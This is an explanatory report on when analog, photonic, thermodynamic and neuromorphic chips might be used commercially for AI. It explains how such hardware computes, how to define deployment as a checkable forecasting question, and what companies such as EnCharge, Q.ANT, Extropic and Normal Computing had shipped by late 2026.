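# Forecasting when analog and other unconventional computing hardware will be used commercially for AI

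## The hardware in question and how it would run AI models

"Unconventional computing hardware" loosely refers to chips that calculate with physical processes other than standard digital logic. Some add up electric currents, some let beams of light interfere, some exploit random thermal fluctuations, and some pass brief electrical spikes as nerve cells do. Nearly all AI models today run on digital chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs). Makers of unconventional hardware hope to take over part of that work while using much less energy and money. Forecasting when they will succeed first requires knowing what each kind of machine does and which part of an AI model it could run.

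A digital chip stores every number as a row of zeros and ones, and its designers work hard to hide the physical behavior of its circuits. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (Aifer, Belateche and colleagues, 2025) lists four ideals that conventional design enforces: components other than memory keep no trace of past inputs, signals travel one way, the same input always gives the same output, and a central clock paces the chip. Real circuits retain traces of past inputs, leak signals backwards and fluctuate, so maintaining each ideal takes energy or time. The paper estimates that one multiplication takes tens to hundreds of transistors in a conventional chip and a handful of components in a circuit that uses its physical behavior directly. The estimate leaves out the circuits around the multiplier, and many of the authors work at Normal Computing, a company that develops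 such chips.

### Why neural networks suit it

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by a grid of stored weights and adds up the products. In symbols, output *i* is y_i = Σ_j W_ij x_j, and the whole operation is a matrix-vector multiplication. It dwarfs everything else the network does. Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, count the operations in GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, where 12,288 numbers represent each token (a word or piece of a word). One step in each layer expands those to 49,152 numbers, which takes about 604 million multiply-and-add operations per token. The nonlinear function that comes next only has to touch each of the 49,152 results once. Running times agree with the count: in the tests of *Mitigating the Bandwidth Wall via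 Data-Streaming System-Accelerator Co-Design* (2026), matrix multiplication took 99% of a transformer's inference time. (A transformer is the type of network behind today's language models, and inference means running a trained model.)

The sums also do not have to be exact. IBM Research's *The future of analog AI hardware* starts from that premise, contrasting AI with rocket trajectories and tax software, which need exact answers. Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, said in a February 2026 interview for Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier* that weights with very few bits work well when each block of them shares a scaling factor. This tolerance for imprecision helps analog hardware, but digital designers can use it too.

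The larger attraction is that this hardware could move less data. Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenJoule*, give measured energies for Nvidia's A100 GPU of 0.70 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for one 16-bit matrix operation and 104.88 picojoules for each byte read from off-chip memory. Fetching a two-byte, 16-bit weight therefore takes about 210 picojoules, roughly 150 times the energy of the multiplication and addition that use it. Memory bandwidth has also fallen further behind arithmetic speed. Ma and Patterson of Google, in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026), report that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs grew 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth grew only 17-fold.

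Digital systems can use less energy fetching weights by batching requests. If a GPU fetches a weight once and applies it to 256 users' requests, the fetch energy falls from 210 picojoules to about 0.8 per request, less than the arithmetic uses. But larger batches make users wait longer, and batching doesn't help with data that differ from user to user, such as the stored record of each conversation. Ma and Patterson describe text generation as limited by memory for reasons like these. Hardware that multiplies where the weights are stored would avoid fetching them, even without batching.

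### One multiplication in an analog memory array

Analog in-memory computing does exactly that. The usual device is a crossbar, a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a memory cell at every crossing. In many designs the cell is a resistor whose value engineers can change with electrical pulses. *Design Space Exploration of In-Memory Computing Implementations for Discrete Fourier Transform* (2026) sets out the standard scheme, which a layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to illustrate. Let the inputs be 2 and 1, and let the layer have to compute

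- y₁ = 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7
- y₂ = 2 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 8

Before computing starts, engineers program the four weights into the cells as conductances, which measure how easily current flows. Here, 10 microsiemens (µS) represents a weight of 1. A digital-to-analog converter then turns the digital inputs into voltages on the rows, at 0.1 volts per unit. Each cell multiplies its input by its weight because, by Ohm's law, the current through it equals the voltage times the conductance. For example, 0.2 volts across 30 µS drives 6 microamperes (µA). The currents from all the cells on a column flow into one wire, where they add according to Kirchhoff's current law.

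| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.2 V | 30 µS gives 6 µA | 20 µS gives 4 µA |
| Row 2, at 0.1 V | 10 µS gives 1 µA | 40 µS gives 4 µA |
| Total current in the column | 7 µA | 8 µA |

An analog-to-digital converter at the bottom of each column measures the total current. One microampere represents 1, so the converters output 7 and 8. All four multiplications happen at once, and the weights stay in their cells. A crossbar with 256 rows and 256 columns would perform 65,536 multiplications in one step.

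Neural networks need negative weights, but resistors cannot have negative conductance. *Low-Rank-Based Approximate Computation with Memristors* (2025) describes the common solution, which is to put the negative weights in a second crossbar and subtract its currents from those of the first. If the weight of 1 in the first column were −1, its cell would be in the second crossbar and the column would give 6 − 1 = 5.

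The method in this example can tolerate some error. If the 30 µS cell drifts to 28 µS, the first column carries 6.6 µA, which a converter that rounds to the nearest microampere still reports as 7. If the cell drifts to 24 µS, the column carries 5.8 µA and the converter wrongly reports 6. In *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) note that cells in real arrays differ from one another, take their programmed values imperfectly and drift with time. They conclude that a developer must train a model, or at least fine-tune it, on the particular system that will run it, and may have to recalibrate later. A cloud company that now copies one trained model onto thousands of identical GPUs would have to do this extra work for each analog system. The converters are another problem because they can use more energy than the analog arithmetic.

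Rewriting cells takes time and energy and gradually wears them out, so a crossbar suits weights that don't change. In a transformer, these are the weights in the feed-forward layers, like the 604-million-operation step above, and in the fixed projections around them. In the tests where matrix multiplication took 99% of the time, two feed-forward layers accounted for about 88%. The attention step, in which the model relates each token to earlier ones, is a much poorer fit because it multiplies matrices that the model has just computed.

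The same limit makes analog hardware better suited to inference than to training, because training changes the weights constantly. Ulmann and colleagues think this matters little, since inference can account for more than 90% of a model's energy use and cost at scale. Mamaluy and colleagues expect training to remain a very large share of total energy use, as developers compete to update their models. If Mamaluy and colleagues are right, the market for analog inference chips is smaller than the chips' makers might hope.

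### Light, randomness and spikes

Photonic chips use light to perform the same matrix-vector multiplication as the crossbar. *What is next for LLMs?*, a review by Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), describes the Mach–Zehnder interferometer as one main building block. It splits light into two arms, shifts the phase of one relative to the other and recombines them, so that the waves reinforce or cancel. Each interferometer applies a 2 × 2 matrix to two light signals, and a mesh of them builds up a larger matrix. A second approach uses microscopic rings that each respond to one wavelength, which lets many signals share a channel without mixing. The results generally go back to electronics for the nonlinear step between layers. Li and colleagues see a potential gain of orders of magnitude in speed and energy efficiency, but attention is again difficult because its matrices depend on the input, and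 long texts need far more memory than photonic systems can yet supply.

Thermodynamic and probabilistic computers draw random samples. A probabilistic computer consists of p-bits, circuits that flicker between 0 and 1, with couplings that make some combinations likelier than others. A programmer sets an energy *E* for each combination, and the machine visits it with probability proportional to exp(−βE), where β is an inverse temperature. For example, if β = 1 and two p-bits have energy −1 when they agree and +1 when they differ, they will agree about 88% of the time. Thermodynamic computers apply the same idea to quantities that vary continuously, such as voltage. In AI, the natural application is the diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise over many random steps. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) uses a GPU to run the neural network and a probabilistic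 computer to do the random sampling. *Generative thermodynamic computing* (2025) encodes the entire noise-removal process in the couplings of the physical device, though only in a digital simulation of one.

The most striking energy claims are for this family, and they should be treated with caution. *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026) cites simulations in which such devices run generative models on a ten-thousandth or even a millionth of the energy a GPU uses, but its own demonstrations run in software. Chao, Tu and colleagues (2026) built a working machine, described in *First hardware demonstration of a continuous-state probabilistic computer with programmable energy-defined sampling*, but they used a reprogrammable digital chip with digitally generated random numbers and left physical noise sources to future work. An ordinary language model also makes only one random draw per token,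 after hundreds of millions of multiplications or more, so even a perfect sampler would save almost no energy. The savings depend on developers adopting models that sample much more.

Neuromorphic hardware borrows from the nervous system. The engineer Carver Mead coined the term in the late 1980s. According to *Roadmap to Neuromorphic Computing with Emerging Technologies* (Mehonic, Ielmini and colleagues, 2024), its meaning now varies between research communities, and some include in-memory computing. The distinctive version is the spiking network, in which an artificial neuron adds weighted spikes from other neurons to an internal state and fires its own spike when the state crosses a threshold. The network does little computing when nothing happens in the input. A chip that runs such a network would replace the dense matrix multiplication with a sparse, event-driven sum, which is attractive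 for a sensor that waits most of the day for a sound or a movement. Mamaluy and colleagues point out that existing neuromorphic platforms are digital circuits. Their savings come from skipped work and shorter data paths and depend on the task, and their throughput is too low for large models.

Researchers are also still working on reversible chips, which save energy by not erasing information, and on superconducting circuits and living cells, both of which *Beyond Silicon* (Fischer, Ay and colleagues, 2026) includes in its survey of physical neural networks.

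### From a design to volume production

Analog and other unconventional chips must pass through the same stages as ordinary ones before customers can rely on them. Engineers design and simulate the circuit, then send the finished design to a factory, a step known as tape-out. The first chips come back for testing some months later. If they have serious faults, the engineers correct the design and pay for another round of fabrication, called a respin. Once the chips work, prospective customers receive samples and spend months on qualification, running their own workloads to check accuracy, reliability and software before they order in quantity.

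Dean said in the Latent Space interview that a chip whose design starts today might take two years to reach a data center. Google designs its AI chips for its own use and already has the software and a customer, so a young company should expect to take longer. The durations below are rules of thumb, not measured averages, and the stages often overlap.

| Stage | Rough duration |
|---|---|
| Design and simulation | 12 to 24 months |
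| Fabrication and packaging after tape-out | 3 to 5 months |
| Testing of the first chips | 2 to 6 months |
| Respin, if necessary | 6 to 9 months |
| Customer samples and qualification | 6 to 12 months |
| Ramp to volume production | 3 to 6 months |

On these figures, a chip reaches volume production 14 to 29 months after tape-out if the first chips work, or 20 to 38 months if the company has to correct the design once (a respin). A company that tapes out a commercial design in December 2026 would ordinarily reach volume between early 2028 and spring 2029, or as late as early 2030 with one respin. Many announced tape-outs are of test chips, which companies build to learn from and never sell. In those cases, the interval starts only when the company tapes out the commercial design.

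Unconventional hardware will tend toward the slow end. The table assumes a factory process that already works, whereas some analog memory cells need materials that few factories have made in quantity. Qualification also takes longer if each chip needs its own fine-tuned copy of the model. Designers also have to guess what models their customers will be running when the chip is ready. Dean said his colleagues try to predict AI workloads two to six years ahead, partly because a chip needs a working life of three to five years. A GPU can still run models its designers didn't foresee, perhaps slowly, but a crossbar built for fixed weights may be of little use if the models of 2030 spend most of their time on attention.

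## Stating the forecast as a question with a checkable answer

Readers can judge a forecast of "commercial deployment" only if it defines the phrase, because people use it for events that may be many years apart. Yole Group's *Market and Technology Trends* forecasts the first shipments of optical processors in 2027 or 2028, but Jon Peddie Research's *Remember optical computing* reports that the German company Q.ANT already has photonic processors running at supercomputing centers in Munich and Jülich.

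The two accounts probably don't conflict. Yole's analysts are describing processors for AI inference. They expect the first ones to go into custom systems that earn money mostly through engineering fees. Direct sales of general-purpose systems would follow in 2028, and the total would approach a million units by 2034. Q.ANT's processors handle images, audio and physics simulations for a few research centers. Depending on the definition of commercial use, these two sources could support almost any date from 2026 to 2034.

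### Five events that people call deployment

The table gives a working definition of each event and the public evidence that would settle whether it has happened.

| Event | What has to happen | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Launch announcement | A company names a product and says customers can order it | A post in the company's newsroom |
| First paid shipment | An outside customer pays for a unit and receives it | The customer's confirmation, a public procurement record, or product revenue in audited accounts |
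| Volume deployment | Customers buy at least 10,000 chips within 12 months, in repeated orders, and run real workloads on them | Unit figures in an annual report, customers' statements, or teardowns of a mass-market product |
| Large-cloud availability | Anyone can rent the hardware from Amazon, Microsoft or Google at a published price | The provider's public catalog |
| 1% of AI computing power sold | The chips supply at least 1% of the computing power of all AI chips sold in a calendar quarter | Independent sales estimates, plus unit figures for the new chip |

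A product announcement is weak evidence of commercial use, and a statement that the product has "shipped" is not much stronger. Extropic (2026), a startup that makes thermodynamic chips, describes its XTR-0 as an experimental desktop platform "shipped to early adopters". Those adopters may not have paid, and an experimental platform is for learning rather than production. A question about the first paid shipment should therefore exclude loans, grants and evaluation kits, as well as sales to the company's own investors.

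The figure of 10,000 is a judgment and should change with the product, because it would be a large order for a startup selling data-center accelerators but might be a trial run for a maker of earbud chips.

Cloud availability also needs a precise definition, because providers often open new hardware to selected customers as a "preview" long before general release, and they use some chips internally that they never rent out. Jon Peddie Research described a commercial cloud deployment of Q.ANT's processors as imminent, but deployment on a small specialist cloud would not meet the definition in the table.

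The events could happen in a different order. A sensor chip could sell in the millions and never appear in a cloud catalog, and a cloud provider could rent out a single rack of hardware that nobody else buys. But some of the probabilities constrain one another. Volume deployment requires paid shipments, so a forecaster who gives volume deployment by 2030 a 30% chance must give a first paid shipment by 2030 at least a 30% chance.

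### A ready-made ladder from the energy industry

Energy agencies have had to separate working technology from sellable technology too. The usual scale for the first is the technology readiness level, or TRL. ARENA's *Technology and commercial readiness tools*, from the Australian Renewable Energy Agency, describes it as running from blue-sky research at level 1 to demonstration of the actual system, over the full range of expected conditions, at level 9. A technology can reach level 9 without having a single buyer. In 2014 the agency therefore published a second scale, the Commercial Readiness Index. Its six levels are

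1. a hypothetical commercial proposition
2. a small commercial trial
3. commercial scale-up
4. multiple commercial applications
5. market competition
6. a "bankable" asset class, which lenders finance as a matter of routine

Q.ANT's installations at research centers would probably score a 2, and volume deployment as defined above is around 3 or 4. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, still uses the index in *State of the Energy Transition*, which grades electricity technologies on both scales.

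The Commercial Readiness Index would make a poor basis for a forecasting question about chips. Its criteria for level 3 include targeted policy support and the first debt financing, which suit a wind farm but not a chip startup that relies on venture capital and customer orders. The level is also a single overall grade, and two careful assessors could disagree about whether a technology was at 3 or 4 on a given date. Such disagreement matters less for helping to design policy, which *Commercial Readiness Index Assessment* (2017), from the International Energy Agency program RETD TCP, describes as the index's original purpose. Level 4 does require public performance data, and a forecaster could borrow that rule by counting a volume deployment only after somebody outside the company has published measurements from it.

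### What 1% of the market would take

The 1% threshold moves away from a new company every year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a company has 1% of the market today and its sales stay flat, its share a year from now will be 1% ÷ 2.5, or 0.4%. More generally, a company whose sales multiply by *g* each year has, after *t* years, a share of

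s_t = s₀ × (g / 2.5)^t

where s₀ is its share today. It has to grow 2.5-fold a year just to stand still.

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs with the same peak rate of 8-bit operations. Its *Data Insights* puts shipments of Google's AI chips, known as TPUs, at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. One percent of all AI chips sold that quarter was therefore more than 20,000 H100-equivalents, and probably far more, because Nvidia sells the most. The last column below uses 20,000 as a rough minimum.

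| Years from now | Market relative to today | Share of a company that starts at 1% with flat sales | Quarterly sales equal to 1% of the market (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | over 20,000 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.4% | over 50,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 0.16% | over 125,000 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 0.06% | over 310,000 |
| 4 | 39.1 | 0.03% | over 780,000 |

To hold 1% four years from now, a company will need about 39 times the volume that makes up 1% today. A startup that now has 0.01% would have to increase its sales about 3,900-fold, or nearly eightfold every year.

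The market may not keep growing this fast. Epoch AI estimates that it grew roughly sixfold in 2023, and growth may have slowed further since 2024, though the signs are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of Nvidia chips. If sales doubled each year, the four-year multiple would be 16 instead of 39, and if they tripled it would be 81. At any of these growth rates, the threshold is far above most definitions of commercial success. Google's TPU line shipped roughly 800,000 chips in that one quarter of 2026, so the million optical processors that Yole expects by 2034 would match about four months of its output. Yole's forecast could come true while optical processors remained well below 1%.

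According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the data cover chips from Amazon, AMD, Cambricon, Huawei, Nvidia and Google. None of the startups selling analog or photonic processors is on that list, so to settle the question a forecaster would have to get the new chip's sales from elsewhere and divide them by Epoch AI's total. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its 90% intervals run about 1.5-fold in either direction, so a measured 1% could easily be 0.7% or 1.5%. The question should therefore specify that the central estimate will be used.

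The answer also depends on the unit used to measure the new hardware's share. Peak 8-bit operations are a specification on paper, and an analog chip whose results are only accurate to four or five bits has no obvious 8-bit rating. Counting watts or dollars instead would undercount efficient hardware. If a new chip did the same arithmetic with a tenth of the electricity, chips supplying 1% of the computing power would use only about 0.1% of the electricity.

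### Workload, hardware, deadline and source

A question about deployment should also name the workload. A spiking chip that listens for a wake word in a sensor, an analog chip that runs a small model in a laptop, and an accelerator that serves a large language model in a data center have different customers and competitors. Training is harder than inference for analog arrays. According to Jon Peddie Research, Q.ANT's chief executive, Michael Förtsch, has acknowledged that the return on investment for language-model inference remains elusive. A data-center operator would therefore learn very little from a "yes" for Q.ANT's present workloads.

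The question must also define which hardware counts. Contrary Research describes two products from the American company Lightmatter: Passage, which carries data between chips as light, and Envise, which computes with light. If the question's wording is just "photonic AI hardware", a big order for Passage could settle it as "yes" even though no optical computing had taken place. Requiring a chip to be wholly analog would exclude practically every design, since they keep converters and some digital logic. A workable rule is that the chip must do more than half of the workload's multiply-and-add operations using the physical process that the forecast is about. Thermodynamic chips need another rule because their main job is drawing random samples. The question could require them to draw more than half of the samples that the model uses.

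Deadlines should be full dates, because "by 2030" can mean the start or the end of that year. Asking the same question for several dates, such as the ends of 2028, 2030 and 2035, also helps. The production stages set out earlier make some dates nearly impossible, such as the end of 2027 for volume production by a company that hasn't yet taped out its commercial design.

Finally, the question has to specify who decides the answer and what evidence counts. Private chip companies rarely publish sales figures, so many cases will remain unclear. The simplest rule is that the answer is "no" unless public evidence appears within, say, six months of the deadline. Forecasters then estimate the chance of *publicly confirmed* deployment, which is a little lower than the chance of deployment.

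### Questions already on forecasting platforms

Of the few questions about this kind of hardware on forecasting sites, the closest to AI is Barnett's *Will photonic tensor cores be ubiquitous in machine learning by 2030?* on Metaculus, where volunteers estimate probabilities. A photonic tensor core is an optical circuit for matrix multiplication. The community's estimate was 13% in December 2024, from 96 forecasters, and by November 2025 Metaculus showed 7%. "Ubiquitous" is a much stronger condition than any event in the ladder above, so someone could agree with the 7% and still think a company will probably sell photonic processors for AI by 2030.

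Manifold, where people bet play money, has looser questions. Its question *Will there be a mass-produced reversible computer on the market by 2032?* stood at 25% in December 2024. Despite the title, the criteria don't require mass production. They require only that consumers can buy a reversible computer by December 31, 2031, that its maker markets it as reversible or adiabatic, that outside experts don't dispute the label, and that its main computing units save energy. These probabilities are not very precise, since a question on whether an optical computer would reach the consumer market before 2025 was still at 11% that month, with only weeks left.

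The criteria for Manifold's question *Will different hardware be used for training and for inference of neural-networks?* were too loose. Its creator planned to settle it by personal judgment. The probability jumped to 94% within hours, and commenters pointed out that the answer was already yes, since phones run networks trained on other hardware.

Precise criteria can still surprise people. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Which of the following companies will announce a new neuromorphic chip* (2022) counted new chips and any new system containing at least one neuromorphic chip. Intel then announced Kapoho Point, a compact system built around its existing Loihi 2 chip, so the answer for Intel was yes. The crowd's final forecast had been 19%. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast error, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The 19% forecast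 scored (1 − 0.19)² ≈ 0.66, and would have scored 0.04 if Intel had announced nothing.

No question on these platforms appears to cover volume deployment of analog inference chips, or their arrival in a large provider's cloud.

### Rewriting a vague prediction

State of the Future's *Optical Computing*, a newsletter article, makes this prediction for 2030: "Optoelectronic processing chips will have a 30% market share in high-performance computing." It sounds exact because of the number. But the share could be of revenue, chips or computing power, and "high-performance computing" could mean scientific supercomputers alone or AI data centers too. A chip with optical links and ordinary digital arithmetic might also qualify. A version that somebody could score is:

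> Will at least 150 of the 500 systems on the November 2030 TOP500 list contain processors that perform more than half of their multiply-and-add operations with light? Optical links between chips do not count. The answer depends on the processors listed for each system and on how the manufacturers' technical documents describe their operation.

The TOP500 is a twice-yearly ranking of the fastest supercomputers, and 150 systems are 30% of it. The newsletter's writers might object that the list leaves out most commercial AI data centers, which is a fair complaint. The answer is also so likely to be no that the question would teach forecasters almost nothing, and a threshold of five systems would be more informative. For AI, a more useful question in the same form is:

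> Will any company deliver at least 10,000 analog in-memory computing chips to paying customers who use them for data-center inference, within a 12-month period between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2030? A chip counts only if it performs more than half of its multiply-and-add operations by analog in-memory computing. The answer is no unless a company filing, a named customer or an independent analyst confirms the deliveries by June 30, 2031.

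## What has shipped by late 2026 and how announced dates have held

As of December 5, 2026, no maker of unconventional hardware appears to have reached the 10,000 chips a year that count here as volume deployment for AI. BrainChip, an Australian-listed maker of neuromorphic chips, has come closest. It began production shipments in July but has given no unit figures, and its chip is digital. Q.ANT's photonic processors are running at two German supercomputing centers. The other companies are further behind, and one of the best funded has not yet built a chip.

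The table compares each company's announcements with what somebody outside the company has confirmed.

| Company | Furthest step it has announced | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| EnCharge (analog) | EN100 accelerator, with two rounds of early access | The launch only |
| Mythic (analog) | Chips since 2021, a digital partner in 2026 | A demonstration system |
| Q.ANT (photonic) | Processors on sale | Installations in Munich and Jülich |
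| Quantum Computing Inc. (photonic) | NeuraWave card, open to orders | No deliveries |
| Neurophos (photonic) | First commercial systems in 2028 | No product yet |
| Lightmatter (photonic) | Optical links on sale, computing still in research | No computing product |
| Extropic (thermodynamic) | Dozens of test platforms shipped, next chip taped out | No evidence of payment |
| Normal Computing (thermodynamic) | CN101 test chip | A successful first test, according to a public funder |
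| Unconventional AI (oscillator-based) | An AI model running on a simulated chip | No chip as of June 2026 |
| BrainChip (neuromorphic, digital) | Production shipments of the AKD1500 | No unit figures |

A blank record doesn't prove that nothing has shipped. EnCharge and BrainChip both have defense customers or partners, who seldom publish what they buy.

### Analog in-memory chips

EnCharge AI grew out of research at Princeton. Its chief executive, Naveen Verma, dates the crucial advance to 2017, when his laboratory adapted techniques from precision analog circuits to control noise. He told Investment Reports (2026) that he waited until 2022 to start the company because the chip still needed software and a complete system around it. The design stores charge on capacitors, whose behavior depends mainly on their geometry, so ordinary factories can make it. EnCharge announced its first product,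 the EN100, on May 29, 2025. It comes as a small card for laptops or a larger four-chip card for workstations.

Eighteen months later, there was still little evidence of commercial sales. Peddie (2026), in *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*, found no general availability date, price, named customers, unit sales or language-model benchmark. EnCharge had filled one early-access round and announced a second, but the participants may not have paid. Peddie classifies the product as pre-volume.

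Verma expects larger deployments toward the end of 2027. In June 2026 he said the company was going through qualification with its partners, including checks on heat, mechanical fit and manufacturing. The rules of thumb given earlier allow 9 to 18 months for qualification and ramp-up together. Late 2027 is about 17 months after he spoke, so the date is plausible but leaves hardly any room for delay.

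EnCharge also depends on a handful of laptop makers. One popular laptop with an EN100 card could take it past 10,000 chips in weeks, but if the makers decline, it may have to wait for their next models. Money could be another constraint. EnCharge reports raising more than $144 million. Peddie found no funding round after February 2025 and nothing to support a published figure of over $450 million. EnCharge expects to ramp up production in late 2027 and will probably have to raise more first, so a new round would be a useful sign of progress.

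Mythic, which stores weights in flash memory cells, released its M1076 chip in 2021 but ran out of cash in November 2022 and nearly closed. A $13 million round in March 2023 kept a smaller company going, and it raised another $125 million in December 2025. Taner Ozcelik, who joined as chief executive about two years ago, has since changed the company's product and finances.

In November 2026, Ozcelik spoke with Harold (2026, *Mythic and Videantis*) about a partnership with Videantis, a designer of digital processors. He described Mythic's chip as a matrix multiplier that handles 95% of the problem, and he wants an efficient digital processor for the other 5%. That 5% limits the total saving. If the shares refer to energy on a GPU, and the analog part cuts its share 100-fold while the rest stays the same, total energy falls to 0.95/100 + 0.05, or about 6% of the original, a 17-fold saving.

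Videantis also brings a commercial record that Mythic lacks, since its technology is in a rearview-camera product running in more than 30 million cars. That technology is digital, so the figure doesn't measure demand for analog chips. Harold's interview covers a demonstration system and software but includes no shipment figures for Mythic's own hardware.

Digital in-memory computing has got further than analog. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Coolest Semiconductor Startups Of 2026 (So Far)*, lists d-Matrix, whose Corsair accelerator is in full production, and Axelera AI, which has more than 500 customers. Both use digital logic to do arithmetic in or near memory, which avoids the converters and noise of analog designs. Another company on the list, Fractile, expects its in-memory chips in 2027 and is reportedly discussing a sale to Anthropic. A headline about "in-memory" chips is therefore not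 evidence for analog ones. If anything, d-Matrix and Axelera make it harder for analog companies to compete, because their products already offer some of the same reduction in data movement.

### Photonic companies that changed course

Lightmatter, which once seemed likely to bring optical computing to data centers, planned in 2020 to have a photonic accelerator on sale by the fall of 2021. By April 2025, when it published impressive results from a photonic processor, it had stopped presenting the processor as a near-term product. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* (2025) opens with a note in which the company describes the work as a look ahead and says it is "fully committed" to today's problem, connecting millions of chips.

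In October 2026 Lightmatter (2026) unveiled new versions of Passage and of its laser modules, along with a network switch and an AI server built with the manufacturer Flex and other partners. The optics sit in the same package as the switch or processor and carry data between chips that compute digitally. In the press release, Lightmatter still calls itself "the leader in photonic (super)computing".

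Lightelligence, founded by researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also shifted partly from computing with light to moving data with it, though it has kept a computing line. In 2021 it demonstrated PACE, a photonic machine for a class of optimization problems, and in 2023 it introduced Hummingbird and Photowave, which both use light to move data. PsiQuantum started in quantum computing. *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company now has a laboratory prototype of a switch for GPU networks, with eight ports compared with 136 on Google's mirror-based switches.

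Ruti Ben-Shlomi, who runs the photonic computing company LightSolver, gives a technical reason for such moves in *How photonic computing can move from promise to commercialization*. She explains that photonic chips are mostly flat, so a larger calculation means linking several of them and losing signal at each link. The chips also can't store data as light, so the signal has to be converted back to electronic form repeatedly, and in large circuits it becomes weak and noisy. She rates fully optical free-space systems as more feasible in the near term, but she has an interest in the comparison, since LightSolver doesn't build flat photonic chips.

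Lightmatter gives a compatible explanation that focuses on customers. An optical link works with the GPUs and models that data centers already have, while an optical processor needs new software, and possibly retrained models, before it brings in any revenue. While cloud companies are spending heavily on networks, a photonics startup can get paid sooner by selling links. This takes engineers and money away from optical computing over the next few years. It may help later, because the same factories will gain experience making lasers and modulators in quantity.

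### Photonic companies still selling computation

Q.ANT has the best evidence of use among the photonic computing companies covered here, because its processors are installed at named institutions. It opened orders for its first photonic server in November 2024 and promised deliveries from February 2025. The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre, near Munich, received a processor in July 2025, and Jülich followed. These installations count as a first paid shipment only if the centers bought the machines.

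Quantum Computing Inc., an American company, sells a card called NeuraWave that combines photonic and digital circuits. It is designed for tasks such as predicting time series and spotting anomalies, not for running large language models. Quantum Zeitgeist's *QCi's NeuraWave Cuts AI Inference Power With Photonics* describes the card as ready for deployment, with units in manufacturing and open to orders. This counts as a launch announcement, but no customer has publicly confirmed receiving a card. The announcement date is unclear because the article places it about thirteen months after the SC25 conference of November 2025, and thirteen months have not yet passed.

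Neurophos aims at data centers, a much larger market. It makes very small optical modulators from metamaterials, which are surfaces with fine artificial structure, and hopes to fit a great many on one chip. When it raised $110 million in January 2026, it planned to have hardware for prospective customers to evaluate in 2026, and its first commercial systems and a production ramp in 2028 (*Neurophos raises $110M for photonic chips based around metamaterial modulators*, 2026). It also planned a 2027 pilot with the Norwegian data-center operator Terakraft (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Microsoft's venture fund M12 called the plan realistic, but M12 is one of the investors.

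Eight months later, in September, Neurophos (2026) reported that it had quadrupled its staff during the year and planned to open a small production site in Austin before year-end. The update didn't mention any evaluation units reaching customers. It also named a new chief technology officer, Nathan Kundtz, in place of the one the company had in January. The change could mean trouble with the technology or just a switch from research to manufacturing, and Kundtz has taken a metamaterials company from concept to global sales before. Peddie's company profile, *Neurophos CIM promises super high performance at a fraction of the power*, also describes Neurophos as not yet shipping, with first systems around 2028.

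### Thermodynamic and oscillator chips

Extropic has shipped hardware, but none that a business could use for real work. Its first chip, X0, dates from early 2025, and the XTR-0 test platform followed in the third quarter of that year. Extropic concedes in *Inside X0 and XTR-0* (2025) that X0 "is too small for this to be commercially useful". According to Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026), the company had made dozens of the platforms by summer 2026 and linked some into a cluster that researchers and companies can use remotely.

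The next chip, Z1, has 269,568 p-bits (randomly flickering circuits) and draws less than a watt. Extropic taped it out by summer 2026 and plans early access in 2027 through small sticks, larger cards and a cluster with a billion p-bits. By the rules of thumb given earlier, a mid-2026 tape-out would lead to volume production between autumn 2027 and the end of 2028, or as late as autumn 2029 after a respin. This is consistent with Extropic promising only early access for 2027.

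At 269,568 p-bits per chip, the billion-p-bit cluster would need about 3,700 chips, and Extropic would own them. Even if the project succeeds completely, it would fall well short of 10,000 chips bought by customers.

In July 2026 Extropic (2026) signed a non-binding letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million to help build the first Z1 clusters and to make a successor, Z1.5, at an American factory. Payment depends on a final agreement and on the project reaching its milestones.

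Extropic also needs more uses for its chips, because ordinary language models draw few random samples. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) proposes a transformer-like network in which Z1 would average many random samples to approximate the network's internal values, and digital accelerators would do the rest. The company claims an energy gain of more than 100-fold over GPUs. The work could widen the market for Z1, but it is research on new models for a chip that customers don't have yet, so it doesn't bring a sale closer.

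Normal Computing taped out its thermodynamic test chip, CN101, in June 2025, and the first test succeeded that August. *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026), from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs the work, leaves open how far the approach will scale. In spring 2026, the company's web page *Normal ASICs* still listed benchmarking as a future step. The company's paying customers use its chip-design software, and its AI chip remains a prototype, according to Goldman (2026) in *Normal Computing raises $50M from Samsung Catalyst*. Its revenue therefore doesn't measure demand for thermodynamic hardware.

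When Normal Computing announced the CN101 tape-out, it promised CN201, a chip for high-resolution image generation, in 2026 and CN301, a chip for video, in late 2027 or early 2028. The company didn't specify whether the dates mean a tape-out, a working chip or a product. If CN301 tapes out in December 2027, volume production would ordinarily come between early 2029 and spring 2030, assuming the first chips work.

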